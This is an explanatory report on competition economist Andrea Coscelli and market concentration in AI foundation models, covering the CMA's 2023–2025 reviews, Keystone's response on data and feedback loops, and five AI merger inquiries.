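# Andrea Coscelli on market power and concentration in AI foundation models

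## Coscelli's record at the CMA and the economics of tipping

Andrea Coscelli is an Italian competition economist who ran the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the agency that reviews mergers and enforces competition law, from 2016 to July 2022. He has a first degree from Bocconi University and a doctorate from Stanford. Before joining the CMA's board in 2013, he was a partner at the consultancy Charles River Associates and a director at Ofcom, the telecoms regulator. He now heads the European practice of Keystone, an American consultancy, where he advises companies and government bodies on mergers, antitrust and regulation, according to Keystone's profile. The question here is whether a few companies will dominate the market for foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

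Coscelli has said very little under his own name about market power in AI foundation models. He left the CMA four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and his farewell post, *Andrea Coscelli reflects on his time at the CMA* (2022), covers medicine prices, pandemic refunds, supermarkets and digital platforms but not AI. His speeches on how digital markets end up with one winner show how he reasoned about search engines and social networks, but not what he would say about language models. Keystone has published on AI since he joined, but its unsigned texts give the firm's position and not necessarily his. The CMA began its review of foundation models in May 2023, under his successor Sarah Cardell, and the findings are the CMA's rather than his.

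### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad mass of data that people can adapt to many uses. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, can both draft a letter and correct a computer program. People often adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which is a second and much cheaper round of training on data from one field, as when a law firm trains a model on its own contracts. Many developers keep a model's parameters (the numbers set during training) private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Meta did so with LLaMA 2 in 2023, when most writers still called such models "open-source".

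The AI value chain is the series of stages from raw inputs to finished product. The inputs are data, expertise and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models). Developers often rent compute from cloud providers such as Amazon. Foundation models come next, then fine-tuned models, then applications such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. A company that operates at several stages is vertically integrated. Google, for example, designs AI chips, rents out computing power, trains its own models and builds them into its search engine.

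Vertical integration worries competition authorities mainly because it can allow a company to foreclose rivals, which means shutting them out by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers. In 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had foreclosed rival media players by installing its own on Windows. *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models* (Carugati, 2023), a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, suggests that a company could do the same with AI applications on its own operating system.

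A market tips when a lead makes further gains easier, so that several rivals are reduced to one or a few. The usual example is web search, where Google pulled away from many early competitors. The cause is often a feedback loop in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. In web search, each query, and each result a person clicks on or ignores, helps the engine rank results for the next person.

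### Why costs may favour a few firms

In *Speech at GCR Live*, Coscelli (2020) said digital markets tip because of "two-sidedness, network effects, and large economies of scale". A two-sided market is one where a platform serves two groups that need each other, such as advertisers and readers. Network effects exist where a product gains value as more people use it. In such markets, he argued, firms compete for the whole market rather than for a share of it. Consumers benefit from that contest, and they lose if the incumbent can buy its challenger before the next contest starts.

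Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, focus almost entirely on one item from that list, economies of scale. Training is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many people use the model. For GPT-4, they cite an estimate of more than $100 million. Serving one more user costs little by comparison. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of users and v the cost of serving each user, the average cost per user is F/q + v, which falls as q rises. If F is $100 million, and ignoring v, a developer with one million users must recover $100 from each, while a developer with 100 million users must recover $1. The larger firm can charge less than the smaller one and still have money left for the next model, so a newcomer has to start out large or lose money until it becomes large.

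The argument's logical conclusion is that the market for the most advanced models is a natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can supply it at lower cost than two, because a second would have to pay for much the same training again. Other factors also favour concentration: one model can serve many industries, engineers who can build the best models are scarce, large platforms hold much of the private data, and the computing needed to train large models was doubling roughly every ten months. But Vipra and Korinek did not think that the costs of 2023 would deter entry for long. They feared that the bigger models still to come would create the barrier, and they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. They were also less sure about v than the simple formula suggests, because one answer is cheap but a business may need millions a day.

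Conversations with ChatGPT give OpenAI training data, which can create a feedback loop, but Vipra and Korinek judged network effects "relatively minor" compared with the savings from scale. That weakens any direct comparison with the markets Coscelli knew best, since much of the concentration in search and social media came from users and their data. Foundation models could still tip, but the main cause would be the cost of training.

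In the same year Carugati came to nearly the opposite conclusion and called entry barriers "low or surmountable". His best evidence was Koala, a version of Meta's original LLaMA fine-tuned on high-quality dialogue. The training took six hours and cost less than $100, yet Koala performed about as well as closed models with far more training data. A newcomer could also rent computing power instead of buying it and use some 37,000 free datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Carugati had a reason to doubt the feedback loop too. A search engine must receive an uncommon query several times before it answers well, whereas a language model can often perform an unfamiliar task from a description alone.

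Koala is weaker evidence of low barriers to entry than it seems, because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA and the $100 covered only adapting it. Carugati himself lists LLaMA as available for non-commercial use only, so a start-up could not have sold Koala. He called barriers in chip-making high and put Nvidia's share of separate graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, at 82% in 2022. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65% of the cloud market in early 2023. He also expected problems from firms with a dominant product in another market. In one of his hypothetical cases, Microsoft might require anyone who builds AI applications for Office to use GPT.

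Much of the disagreement is about what customers will pay for. If they insist on the best model available, few firms can afford to supply it and the cost argument is strong. If a cheap adapted model is good enough for most jobs, the cost of training at the frontier matters much less, provided that someone keeps releasing models to adapt. Opinion shifted on both sides within about a year. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of the 2023 paper, wrote of "fierce competition among the leading players". Martens (2024), also writing for Bruegel, treated exponentially growing training costs as an entry barrier that forced start-ups to cooperate with big technology companies. The two statements are compatible because the few firms that can afford these costs can compete fiercely for as long as they keep paying them.

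### What Coscelli did at the CMA

The part of Coscelli's record closest to the AI question is the CMA's *Online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020), which examined whether Google and Facebook had market power in search and social media, and where it came from. Coscelli summarised the findings in an October 2020 speech, *Digital Markets*, saying that the two companies' positions had become "unassailable" and that their large user bases were a source of their power. Google's prices were about 30% to 40% higher than those of Microsoft's Bing for comparable search terms.

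The CMA proposed a new regulator, the Digital Markets Unit, which would set a code of conduct for firms with strategic market status, the UK's designation for companies with entrenched power in a digital activity. The unit could also make Google share its click and query data, the record of what people search for and which results they choose, with rival search engines. This would weaken the feedback loop by letting a small engine learn from Google's users. If Vipra and Korinek are right, the remedy would help a small AI developer less, because the developer would still have to pay for training runs. Cheaper access to compute or to a finished model would address that cost more directly. Coscelli is not on record as proposing any version of the remedy for AI models.

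He also pressed for stricter review of digital mergers. In June 2019 the CMA published a study of past merger decisions, commissioned from the Italian consultancy Lear, and Coscelli spoke about it in Paris the same day. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *CMA publishes digital merger retrospective and calls for views*, took the study and speech together as a sign of a tougher line on acquisitions by large digital companies. Such deals are hard to assess because nobody knows whether the small target would have grown into a serious rival. Coscelli rejected some people's view that an authority in doubt should let the deal through. He said that the legal test was the balance of probabilities, however uncertain the future, and that a wrong clearance harms consumers most in markets prone to tipping.

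Coscelli went further in *Ahead of the curve*, a lecture he gave in February 2021. The five largest digital firms had made some 400 acquisitions between 2008 and 2018, and no competition authority had blocked any of them. He said that digital markets could tip quickly towards monopoly, that market forces were unlikely to correct the result, and that antitrust cases often came too late. He therefore wanted the CMA to be able to intervene against the most powerful platforms on a lower standard of proof. His claim about market forces matters most for AI, and it rests on the history of platforms. He did not explain in the lecture how to tell in advance which new markets will behave like the old ones. The closest he came to a test was the list of features in his 2020 speech.

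The tougher approach led the CMA to try to make Meta undo its completed purchase of Giphy, a maker of animated images. Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s UK Antitrust Cop Steps Down With Job Not Quite Done* reports that the CMA was the first authority to attempt this with a technology company. Critics accused the agency of acting as the world's policeman, and a policy director at a group that supports digital start-ups expressed relief at Coscelli's departure. Coscelli told Bloomberg that every intervention has losers and that some of them will complain.

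He counted the CMA's data and technology teams among his best achievements. The Data, Technology and Analytics unit hired people with doctorates in physics or applied mathematics, whom a competition agency would not normally employ, to study how companies use algorithms. Coscelli said in October 2020 that this work would become more important as firms made more use of machine learning and AI, and that firms ought to be able to explain what their algorithms produce. *Algorithms*, the paper that followed in January 2021, treated AI as one kind of algorithm among several and dealt with harms such as personalised prices and collusion. It came out almost two years before ChatGPT and covered how firms use algorithms on their customers, not who supplies the models. The unit continued after he left, and the CMA later told a parliamentary committee that it had nine data scientists, who among other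 things advised investigators on companies' use of machine learning.

The Digital Markets Unit, which opened within the CMA in 2021, fared worse. It needed legislation before it could impose anything, and in 2022 the government left the bill out of the Queen's Speech, the yearly statement of planned laws. Shortly before he left, Coscelli complained to the Financial Times that without the UK having its own rules, "in practice we become a rule taker because of the cost of divergence", remarks repeated in City A.M.'s *UK to take ‘back seat’ as EU leads the way*. He meant that global companies would build their products around the EU's new digital law, and that the UK would have to accept the result. Parliament passed the legislation in 2024.

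### Keystone and its clients

Keystone (2022) announced on 29 November, the day before ChatGPT came out, that Coscelli would join on 3 January 2023 as a partner and co-head its European practice with the economist Cristina Caffarra. By September 2024, Keystone named only Coscelli as the leader of its European operations.

Keystone's chief executive, Greg Richards, said in the firm's announcement that it had served "the largest technology companies" for two decades. *Strategy, economics & technology consulting in the era of digital transformation*, a page by the Keystone investor RLH Equity, lists Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook as clients, and Built In's company profile, *Keystone Strategy*, adds Oracle. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are all cloud providers, and Facebook's parent, Meta, makes the LLaMA models. Neither page links a client to a particular piece of work.

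Keystone has disclosed one recent project for a cloud provider, a 2025 estimate of how many jobs Amazon supports and how much it adds to national output. Amazon credits Keystone with the impact figures on its website, most of which are as of December 2025. The project was not advice on competition in AI, but it does show a current working relationship with the largest cloud company.

The firm discloses much less about its AI cases. Keystone says on its website that it is "involved in several matters" that centre on generative AI, but names no client. One of the London office's managers advises on AI, among other products, under the EU and UK digital markets laws, according to Keystone's *Francesca Montrasio*, which also names no client. A 2026 profile on the events site of Global Competition Review, a trade publication, lists generative AI among the firm's fields of expertise. It is not known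 which companies pay for this advice, whether they are incumbents or challengers, or whether Coscelli works on any of it. Consultancies usually keep such information confidential, so its absence is not evidence of bias, but nobody outside the firm can tell whether Keystone had a client with a stake in the matter when, in September 2023, it published *Laying the foundations for competition in AI*, its unsigned response to the CMA's first report on foundation models.

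## September 2023: the CMA's initial report and Keystone's response

The CMA published the first findings of its review on 18 September 2023 in *AI Foundation Models*, known as the initial report. CMA staff had heard from more than 70 developers, business users, consumer and trade bodies and academics, and had reviewed recent technical research. They examined competition between developers, how foundation models might affect competition in other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. They left out copyright, online safety, data protection and security, according to the CMA's press release of the same day, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*.

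The initial report surveyed a young industry and made no finding against any company. The CMA did not define a market in the legal sense, and it had no systematic figures on users or revenue to show which firms were leading. It counted about 160 models, and classed 68 as open, 60 as closed and 31 as available on limited terms, for example through a paid interface. New firms were still entering the industry. Mistral, a French start-up, had raised $113 million four weeks after it was founded, and businesses that built products on foundation models told the CMA that they could switch supplier fairly easily.

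The CMA listed the questions that would determine how competition developed, chiefly whether developers would come to need private data, whether models would keep growing, whether customers would insist on the best model available, whether one general model could replace many specialised ones, and whether open models would stay competitive. Depending on the answers, many firms might be able to challenge the leaders, or a handful might control the leading models and impose unfair prices and terms. The CMA called these outcomes stylised and did not predict either one or give probabilities, though it singled out restrictions on data and computing power as a concern.

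In place of a forecast it proposed seven principles:

- Access: developers can get the inputs they need without unnecessary restrictions.
- Diversity: open and closed business models both survive.
- Choice: businesses have enough options in how they use foundation models.
- Flexibility: they can switch between models or use several at once.
- Fair dealing: firms do not bundle products, or favour their own, in ways that harm competition.
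- Transparency: users know the risks and limits of what a model produces.
- Accountability: developers and deployers answer for the outputs that consumers receive.

The principles were not binding, although Sarah Cardell said the CMA was "ready to intervene where necessary". In April 2024 the CMA reduced the principles to six by merging flexibility into choice and fair dealing, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

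Keystone called the initial report "solid" and found the principles hard to disagree with, which was partly a criticism. Nearly everyone can support access without unnecessary restrictions, but they may disagree about which restrictions are necessary. Keystone wanted the CMA to say more about remedies, and especially about data. It had already set out its own view on 7 September 2023, eleven days before the initial report, in *You Are What You Eat*, a paper for a trade journal on technology regulation. Keystone's website names no author for either the response or the paper, so this report attributes their arguments to the firm, not to Coscelli.

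The paper treats data as a production input at every stage of the AI value chain and warns of three risks. Training data is becoming more opaque, which makes it hard to credit the people who supplied it. High-quality data is scarce and likely to get scarcer. Unequal access to data may also create network effects that make it harder for small firms to compete.

### Opaque data and its price

In its argument about opacity, Keystone noted that most developers of leading models do not systematically disclose what they trained on. Identifying the training data from a finished model is very difficult, especially with text. A publisher therefore cannot easily find out whether a developer used its archive, or how much the archive improved the model, and so has little basis for setting a price. Data owners who expect to be underpaid may produce less data or refuse to release it. Keystone feared that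 the resulting shortage would hold back training and make it harder to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

This argument is more convincing for some kinds of data than for others. A company that pays doctors to write model answers will stop if the price does not cover their fees. People post on Reddit for their own reasons, so a low price for the archive will not make them post less, although Reddit may block access until it gets a better offer. Data owners were also charging for data in 2023. The CMA cited reports of price rises at Reddit, Stack Overflow and Twitter, and licensing deals that OpenAI had signed with the Associated Press and the image library Shutterstock. People were trading data even though they did not know its exact value, and some may have got a poor price.

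Disclosure would solve only part of the problem. A publisher can learn from a list of sources that its archive went into a model, but not how much worse the model would have been without it. To find that out, someone has to retrain the model without the archive or estimate the effect, and usually only the developer can do either. The EU has since required a public summary of training data under its AI Act, a rule that Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026), in *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI*, describe as the most developed of its kind in the UK and EU debate. Such a summary may help an owner decide whom to ask for payment, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much to ask for.

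Keystone was a little unfair in suggesting that the CMA had overlooked data markets. The CMA had described one possible future in which competing suppliers sell data to all developers on fair terms, and another in which the most useful data is available only to a few developers, for instance because they own large platforms. Keystone did add something on how a seller would arrive at a price, which the CMA had not addressed.

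The warning about scarcity rested on a forecast that both organisations took seriously. The CMA cited a 2022 paper by Villalobos and colleagues, who thought developers could use up the stock of high-quality text within a few years; the CMA put it at three. Some developers told the CMA that they saw no hard limit, only falling returns, because the public data they were now adding was repetitive or poor. Progress in AI had not stalled when the three years ended in autumn 2026. Villalobos and colleagues had already moved the date to between 2026 and 2032 in a 2024 revision. The forecast was too early, but it has not been refuted, since the supply of human writing is still finite. It was still a poor guide to what would limit developers in the short run.

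Abbott and Marar (2025), writing for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, go further in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, calling fears of data scarcity and monopolisation unfounded. They argue that access to data is not currently a barrier to entry because developers can get training data free or buy it in thriving markets. But even in a thriving market, a small developer may not be able to afford the same data as Google. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) makes this objection and predicts that both AI and publishing will consolidate unless all developers can license content on non-discriminatory terms. Access to data therefore depends largely on whether the important licences are exclusive and how much they cost. In 2023 the CMA saw no clear advantage for large companies in buying data, because several start-ups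 had raised so much money. It warned, however, that if courts required developers to get permission to train on pages copied from the web, data would become scarcer or more expensive, and companies that already owned a lot of it would gain.

### Feedback loops

Keystone was most critical of how the CMA handled feedback loops, which Keystone thought could tip the market. The CMA had said it was too early to judge, and Keystone accused it of sidestepping the question of what to do before a market tips. Keystone wanted the CMA to name the warning signs and possible remedies, such as the access to Google's click and query data that the CMA had proposed under Coscelli in 2020.

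The CMA hesitated because the evidence was mixed. Two of the organisations it consulted thought the effect immaterial. Developers do not feed users' ratings and conversations directly into a model. Staff must first check them for quality and safety, so improvements come sporadically and developers can use only so much feedback in practice. But one company with many users said that additional feedback had not yet become less valuable to it. The CMA expected the effect to vary by product. An answer that satisfies one person searching for information about a train strike will probably satisfy the next, whereas a lawyer's corrections to an unusual contract help few other people. Keystone accepted that feedback matters less where people's needs are very specific.

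A small model shows why the strength of the loop matters so much. It is an invented illustration and comes from neither Keystone nor the CMA. Two rivals divide a market, and the leader's share is s. After each round of product improvement its new share, s', is

s' = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(2s − 1)))

Here k measures how strongly a lead in users improves the product and so attracts more users, and 2s − 1 is the gap between the two firms' market shares. If the firms are level, each keeps half the market. Each round multiplies a small gap by about k/2, so the gap shrinks if k is below 2 and grows if k is above 2. The table shows what happens to a leader that starts with 60% of the market.

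| Feedback strength (k) | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 61% | 62% | 64% | 75% |
| 3 | 65% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

A feedback loop does not always tip a market. With k at 1, the loop is too weak to preserve the lead. A regulator would struggle to spot the case in the middle row, because a leader whose share rises from 60% to 64% over five rounds does not look like a company on its way to 75%. Real market shares also move for other reasons, such as a rival's better model or a default setting on a phone, and these would easily hide changes of that size. The CMA therefore had some excuse for saying that it was too early to tell.

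In the model, sharing the leader's data with its rival would lower k. If a regulator waited until the leader had a 93% share and then cut k from 3 to 1, that share would fall to 70%, 60% and 55% over the next three rounds. With a weaker remedy that left k at 2.2, it would level off at 75%. An adequate remedy therefore works in this model even when it comes late. The case for acting early, which Coscelli had made about platforms in general, depends on things the formula leaves out. By the time a late remedy arrives, the smaller rival may have run out of money, or its customers may have built their systems around the leader's product.

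Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, doubt that feedback loops of this kind protect incumbents. They argue that if data entrenched its owners and helped them enter neighbouring markets, the largest platforms, such as Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Amazon, should have benefited. ChatGPT's early history supports their argument. The CMA recorded that it had grown faster than any previous app, although OpenAI had had little market presence. But this shows only that a newcomer could enter without a large stock of user data. After entering, OpenAI began to collect such data itself, and a feedback loop could then protect it just as one could protect Google.

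The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2024), an American think tank, raised a different objection in comments to the EU. It argued that many calls for intervention rested on fears about data, and that the large technology companies were an important source of competition for the then-leading AI firms, so keeping them out might do more harm than good. That is a strong argument against barring Google from the market, but a weaker one against Keystone's idea of making a dominant firm share data, since the firm could still compete.

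Keystone had a point about warning signs. The CMA listed developments that could undermine its principles, including harmful mergers, restrictions on switching, closed ecosystems and the bundling of products, but it listed none related to feedback. Yet its own analysis contained a usable sign. The CMA said that data feedback would matter much more if firms became able to feed user data into their models automatically and in real time. It also noted that the market could tip because of plug-ins, which let users do things like book a restaurant or a flight through a chatbot. If users prefer the chatbot with the most plug-ins, and developers make plug-ins for the chatbot with the most users, one chatbot could gain the kind of power an app store has. This is closer to the two-sided markets Coscelli described in 2020 than training on user ratings is.

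### Alignment data

Alignment data is a set of examples and judgements, mostly made by people, that developers use to steer a model's outputs. A worker might write a good answer to a medical question, or compare two of the model's answers and mark the safer one. Keystone complained that the CMA "sits on the fence" about whether the cost of such data keeps firms out of the market, and called this a significant gap.

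The CMA had reported a disagreement among the people it consulted. Some said that alignment data was expensive and hard to get because good annotation takes skill, and that a model for medical use might need input from highly trained professionals. Others said that buying the data from specialist suppliers would cost tens of millions of dollars, which they thought a start-up with venture capital could pay. These views are largely compatible. A bill of $30 million, for example, would have taken about a quarter of Mistral's first $113 million, which is painful but possible, while a university laboratory could not have paid it. Alignment data looks like a secondary barrier compared with the cost of training a model like GPT-4.

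There were cheaper ways to get alignment data. Volunteers had written and rated conversations for a free collection called Open Assistant, though one of the organisations consulted thought that such efforts lagged behind commercial suppliers. The developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, trained Meta's LLaMA further on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. They put the computing cost at about $300 and said that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Keystone wrote that the CMA was sceptical about the long-term viability of open alignment data, but the CMA's doubt was mainly about training on ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI's terms forbade using them to develop competing models, and Google had a similar rule. The CMA described purpose-made open collections as untested but likely to be important for research. The difference matters for competition policy because public funding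 for open data would help if the obstacle is money, but the CMA would have to look at the leading developers' contracts if those are the obstacle.

### Open models, synthetic data and YouTube

Keystone also reported the CMA's views on three disputed matters, and made two of them sound firmer than they were. It wrote that the CMA seemed not to expect open models to compete with closed ones in the long run, or applications built on them to be commercially viable. The CMA had said that the outcome was unclear.

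The evidence in 2023 was mixed on whether open models could compete with closed ones. On MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects, the largest version of Meta's open LLaMA 2 scored 68.9%, close to the 70.0% of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 but well below GPT-4's 86.4%. A leaked memo by a Google engineer argued that open models were cheaper, easier to adapt and a real constraint on closed ones. Claims about cheap models like Vicuna were less reliable, since developers tended to choose measures on which their models did well, and these models, like Koala, depended on someone else's pre-training. One prominent contributor told the CMA that it intended to stop developing foundation models. Meta allowed commercial use of LLaMA 2 but excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and restricted using its outputs to improve other language models. The US Federal Trade Commission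 had also warned of firms that start out open to attract business and later restrict access.

The CMA nevertheless thought that open models could restrain the prices of closed ones even if they performed less well. Sorting customer reviews or writing product descriptions does not require the best model, so for such tasks a supplier of a closed model has to consider that customers can download a cheaper open one.

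Keystone openly disagreed with the CMA only about synthetic data, which is generated by computer rather than collected. The CMA noted that synthetic data costs less at scale, comes already labelled and avoids some privacy and copyright problems. But it also cited two studies of "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models pick up their defects and gradually lose information from the original data. It concluded that synthetic data might not provide an immediate alternative. Keystone thought even this conclusion was too optimistic about pre-training.

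Later work has favoured the CMA's more open position. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models collapsed when generated data replaced the original data, but not when the generated data was added to the original. In the same year Meta said that most of the examples it used to fine-tune Llama 3 were synthetic. This makes a general shortage of data less likely but does not necessarily help small firms. The best synthetic data tends to come from the best models, and the companies that own those models can forbid competitors to train on their outputs, as OpenAI already did in 2023.

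Keystone wrote that, in the CMA's preliminary view, YouTube might give Google an advantage because it holds a vast number of videos of people talking, with subtitles. The CMA had only mentioned speculation to that effect, and noted in a footnote that its source was speculative. It had better evidence about web indexes, the sorted copies of the web that search engines keep. Website owners who want to appear in search results are less likely to block a search engine's crawler, and the index helps to separate useful pages from junk. One organisation estimated that cleaning ordinary web data to the same standard would cost tens of millions of dollars. However, developers had built many strong models without an index.

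Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that such assets should not be assessed one at a time, because dominant firms draw their advantage from layers of data across several markets and stages of AI development rather than from any single dataset. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, an American group critical of corporate concentration. On this view, YouTube matters because Google also has a search index and many users. The argument is plausible but harder to test than a claim about one dataset, because it requires evidence that the combination gives Google something a rival could not get by licensing data from several suppliers.

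## 2024 and 2025: partnerships, cloud and the turn to growth

In September 2023 the CMA declined to predict whether a few firms would come to dominate foundation models. It published its second paper on the subject, known as the update paper, on 11 April 2024, and Sarah Cardell presented the findings in Washington the same day. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase*, she said that the CMA had been curious when it began the review and now had "real concerns". A longer technical report followed on 16 April.

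A shortage of models was not the reason. The CMA noted in the technical report that developers had released more than 120 foundation models since September, bringing the known total above 330. Google and Anthropic both claimed to have overtaken GPT-4 on a range of tests. Microsoft said its small 2.7-billion-parameter model, Phi-2, beat a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on some tests of coding and common sense.

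The CMA was concerned because the same few companies appeared at almost every stage of the AI value chain. One of Cardell's charts divided the chain and its neighbouring markets into nine parts, from compute to office software. Google was active in eight of them and Microsoft in seven. The CMA also counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments that involved Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. This is a rough measure because a minor distribution deal counts the same as a $10 billion investment. Cardell accepted that such deals are normal in the technology business and that some independent developers may need them to succeed.

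### How the three risks work

The update paper names three risks: that firms that control key inputs will restrict access to them, that powerful incumbents will use their hold on customers to distort the choice of AI services, and that partnerships will reinforce or extend these firms' existing power.

Compute is the clearest example of a key input. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent it to developers whose models compete with their own. A cloud provider could refuse a rival, charge it more or put it at the back of the queue for scarce chips, but it would lose rental income by doing so. Suppose refusing a rival costs the provider M in profit, and its own products would gain G if the rival then failed for lack of compute. If p is the chance that the rival cannot rent elsewhere, refusal is profitable when p × G is greater than M. With invented figures of $200 million for M and $1 billion for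 G, p must exceed 20%. A developer that can choose among three competing clouds is therefore fairly safe, unlike one with an exclusive contract. G may also be larger than it looks because, as Cardell pointed out, an independent model could become the basis of a new rival in search or office software, where the large companies earn much of their money.

Talent is an input too, because few people can build a leading model. When a large company hires one engineer from a start-up, the engineer gains and the start-up can usually recover. But a company that hires most of the team gets much of what it would have bought in a takeover. Cardell said that businesses were free to compete for staff, but that the CMA had to watch for hiring arrangements with the same result as an acquisition.

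Cloud providers also control a route to customers. A bank that keeps its records on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, will find it easiest to use a model that Azure offers, and Microsoft could give the best terms to its own model or a partner's. The same applies to phones, search engines and office software, where many people will use whichever AI assistant is built in.

A partnership can give a start-up chips that it could not otherwise afford and help it reach customers sooner, but a start-up that relies on one company for both is less likely to challenge that company. Cardell said that some agreements were too complex and opaque for the CMA to assess without its merger powers, and that companies might have designed some to escape the merger rules. She also thought that authorities could "almost certainly" have responded faster to the big platforms over the previous 10 to 15 years, a period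 that includes Coscelli's six years in charge of the CMA.

Keystone had asked the CMA in 2023 for warning signs of a tipping market and for possible remedies, especially for data. The CMA partly met the request for warning signs. It discussed winner-takes-all dynamics in the technical report, and Cardell listed features that would make a partnership more worrying. That list helps to assess a deal between two companies, but it would not reveal a feedback loop within a single company. The CMA offered less on remedies. Cardell cited its cloud investigation, its review of Microsoft and OpenAI, and a study of AI chips as steps to protect access to inputs, but none of these dealt with the price of data or with sharing user data. The CMA had also consulted dozens of other organisations, so Keystone may not have prompted the changes it wanted.

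### Five merger inquiries

The CMA can review a deal only if one company gains a new level of control over another. The lowest level is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing proposals. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest is full legal control. The target must also have enough turnover in the UK, or the two companies must together supply more than a quarter of some product or service there. Between 2023 and 2025 the CMA applied these rules to five AI deals.

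| Companies | What the CMA examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | A small investment and the sale of Mistral's models through Azure | May 2024: outside the merger rules, no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | The hiring of most of Inflection's staff and a licence to its technology | September 2024: a merger, but harmless to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Investment and supply of compute | September 2024: outside the rules, UK turnover and market share too small |
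| Alphabet and Anthropic | Investment and supply of compute | November 2024: outside the rules, no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Whether Microsoft's influence had become control | March 2025: outside the rules, no change of control |

The Inflection decision supports Cardell's point about talent, because the CMA treated the hiring of a team as the purchase of a business. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and was not gaining more. The Mistral case mattered mainly because, as the law firm Weil points out, the CMA used it to explain how a supply contract, and not only a shareholding, might give a cloud provider material influence over a developer. The test is whether the contract makes the developer dependent on the provider.

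The Microsoft and OpenAI inquiry took much longer. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the agency invited comments on 8 December 2023, formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day. Nearly all the work took place in the fifteen months before the launch. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives the reasons for the decision.

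Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since July 2019 and acknowledged during the inquiry that it had held material influence over the company from the start. The CMA had chosen not to investigate in 2019 because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Coscelli was then chief executive, though the decision does not connect him with that choice. A month before the investment, he had argued in Paris that uncertainty about a small company's future was no reason to let a deal through. By 2023 the CMA was too late to challenge the original influence, because it normally has four months to act after a deal, so it needed evidence that Microsoft had since moved from material influence to de facto control.

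Events in November 2023 suggested that it might have. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him, and it then offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. OpenAI reinstated Altman on 21 November, and most of the board was replaced. After reading both companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential but had not driven these events. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but a large majority of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to resign.

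The CMA then looked at whether Microsoft had power over OpenAI through their everyday dealings. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but for years it had been OpenAI's only supplier of compute, and it held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In early 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was independent. It made a deal with Apple, raised money from new investors and sold a business version of ChatGPT to Microsoft's customers.

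In January 2025, during the inquiry, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity as OpenAI's supplier of compute in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It also allowed OpenAI to build data centres with others through Stargate, a venture that planned to invest an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not the power to determine its policy.

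The case may have been closer than it looks, because the CMA gave particular weight to changes only six weeks old. In terms of the compute example, OpenAI's chance of finding another supplier had just improved. The CMA also wrote that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. In four of the five inquiries it considered only whether it had jurisdiction, so we can learn little from these cases about whether the fears of April 2024 were justified. They do show that merger law is hard to use against influence that a company acquires while its partner is still small.

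### Ministers and the CMA

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*, the campaign group Foxglove said the OpenAI decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", citing the government's demand that regulators help the economy to grow.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 wanted more investment and thought regulators were putting investors off. On Christmas Eve the prime minister and two colleagues wrote to more than ten regulators to ask for ideas, as reported in City AM's *Growth mandate won’t harm consumers, says competition watchdog*. The CMA's reply disappointed ministers, and in January 2025 they forced out its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and replaced him on an interim basis with Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive. In May the government used a strategic steer, a formal statement of priorities, to tell the CMA to favour growth and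 investment where it had discretion. By then the CMA had promised to improve the pace, predictability, proportionality and process of its work.

Eben and Reader (2025) argue in *United Kingdom*, a competition law article, that the government was largely trying to change the CMA's reputation. The agency had begun many of the reforms before Bokkerink left, and the previous Conservative government had also told it to support growth. They call its reputation for excessive intervention largely ill-founded, although blocking a few global deals had made it famous among investors. But they expect some of the later proposals, including narrowing which mergers the CMA reviews, to substantively change enforcement.

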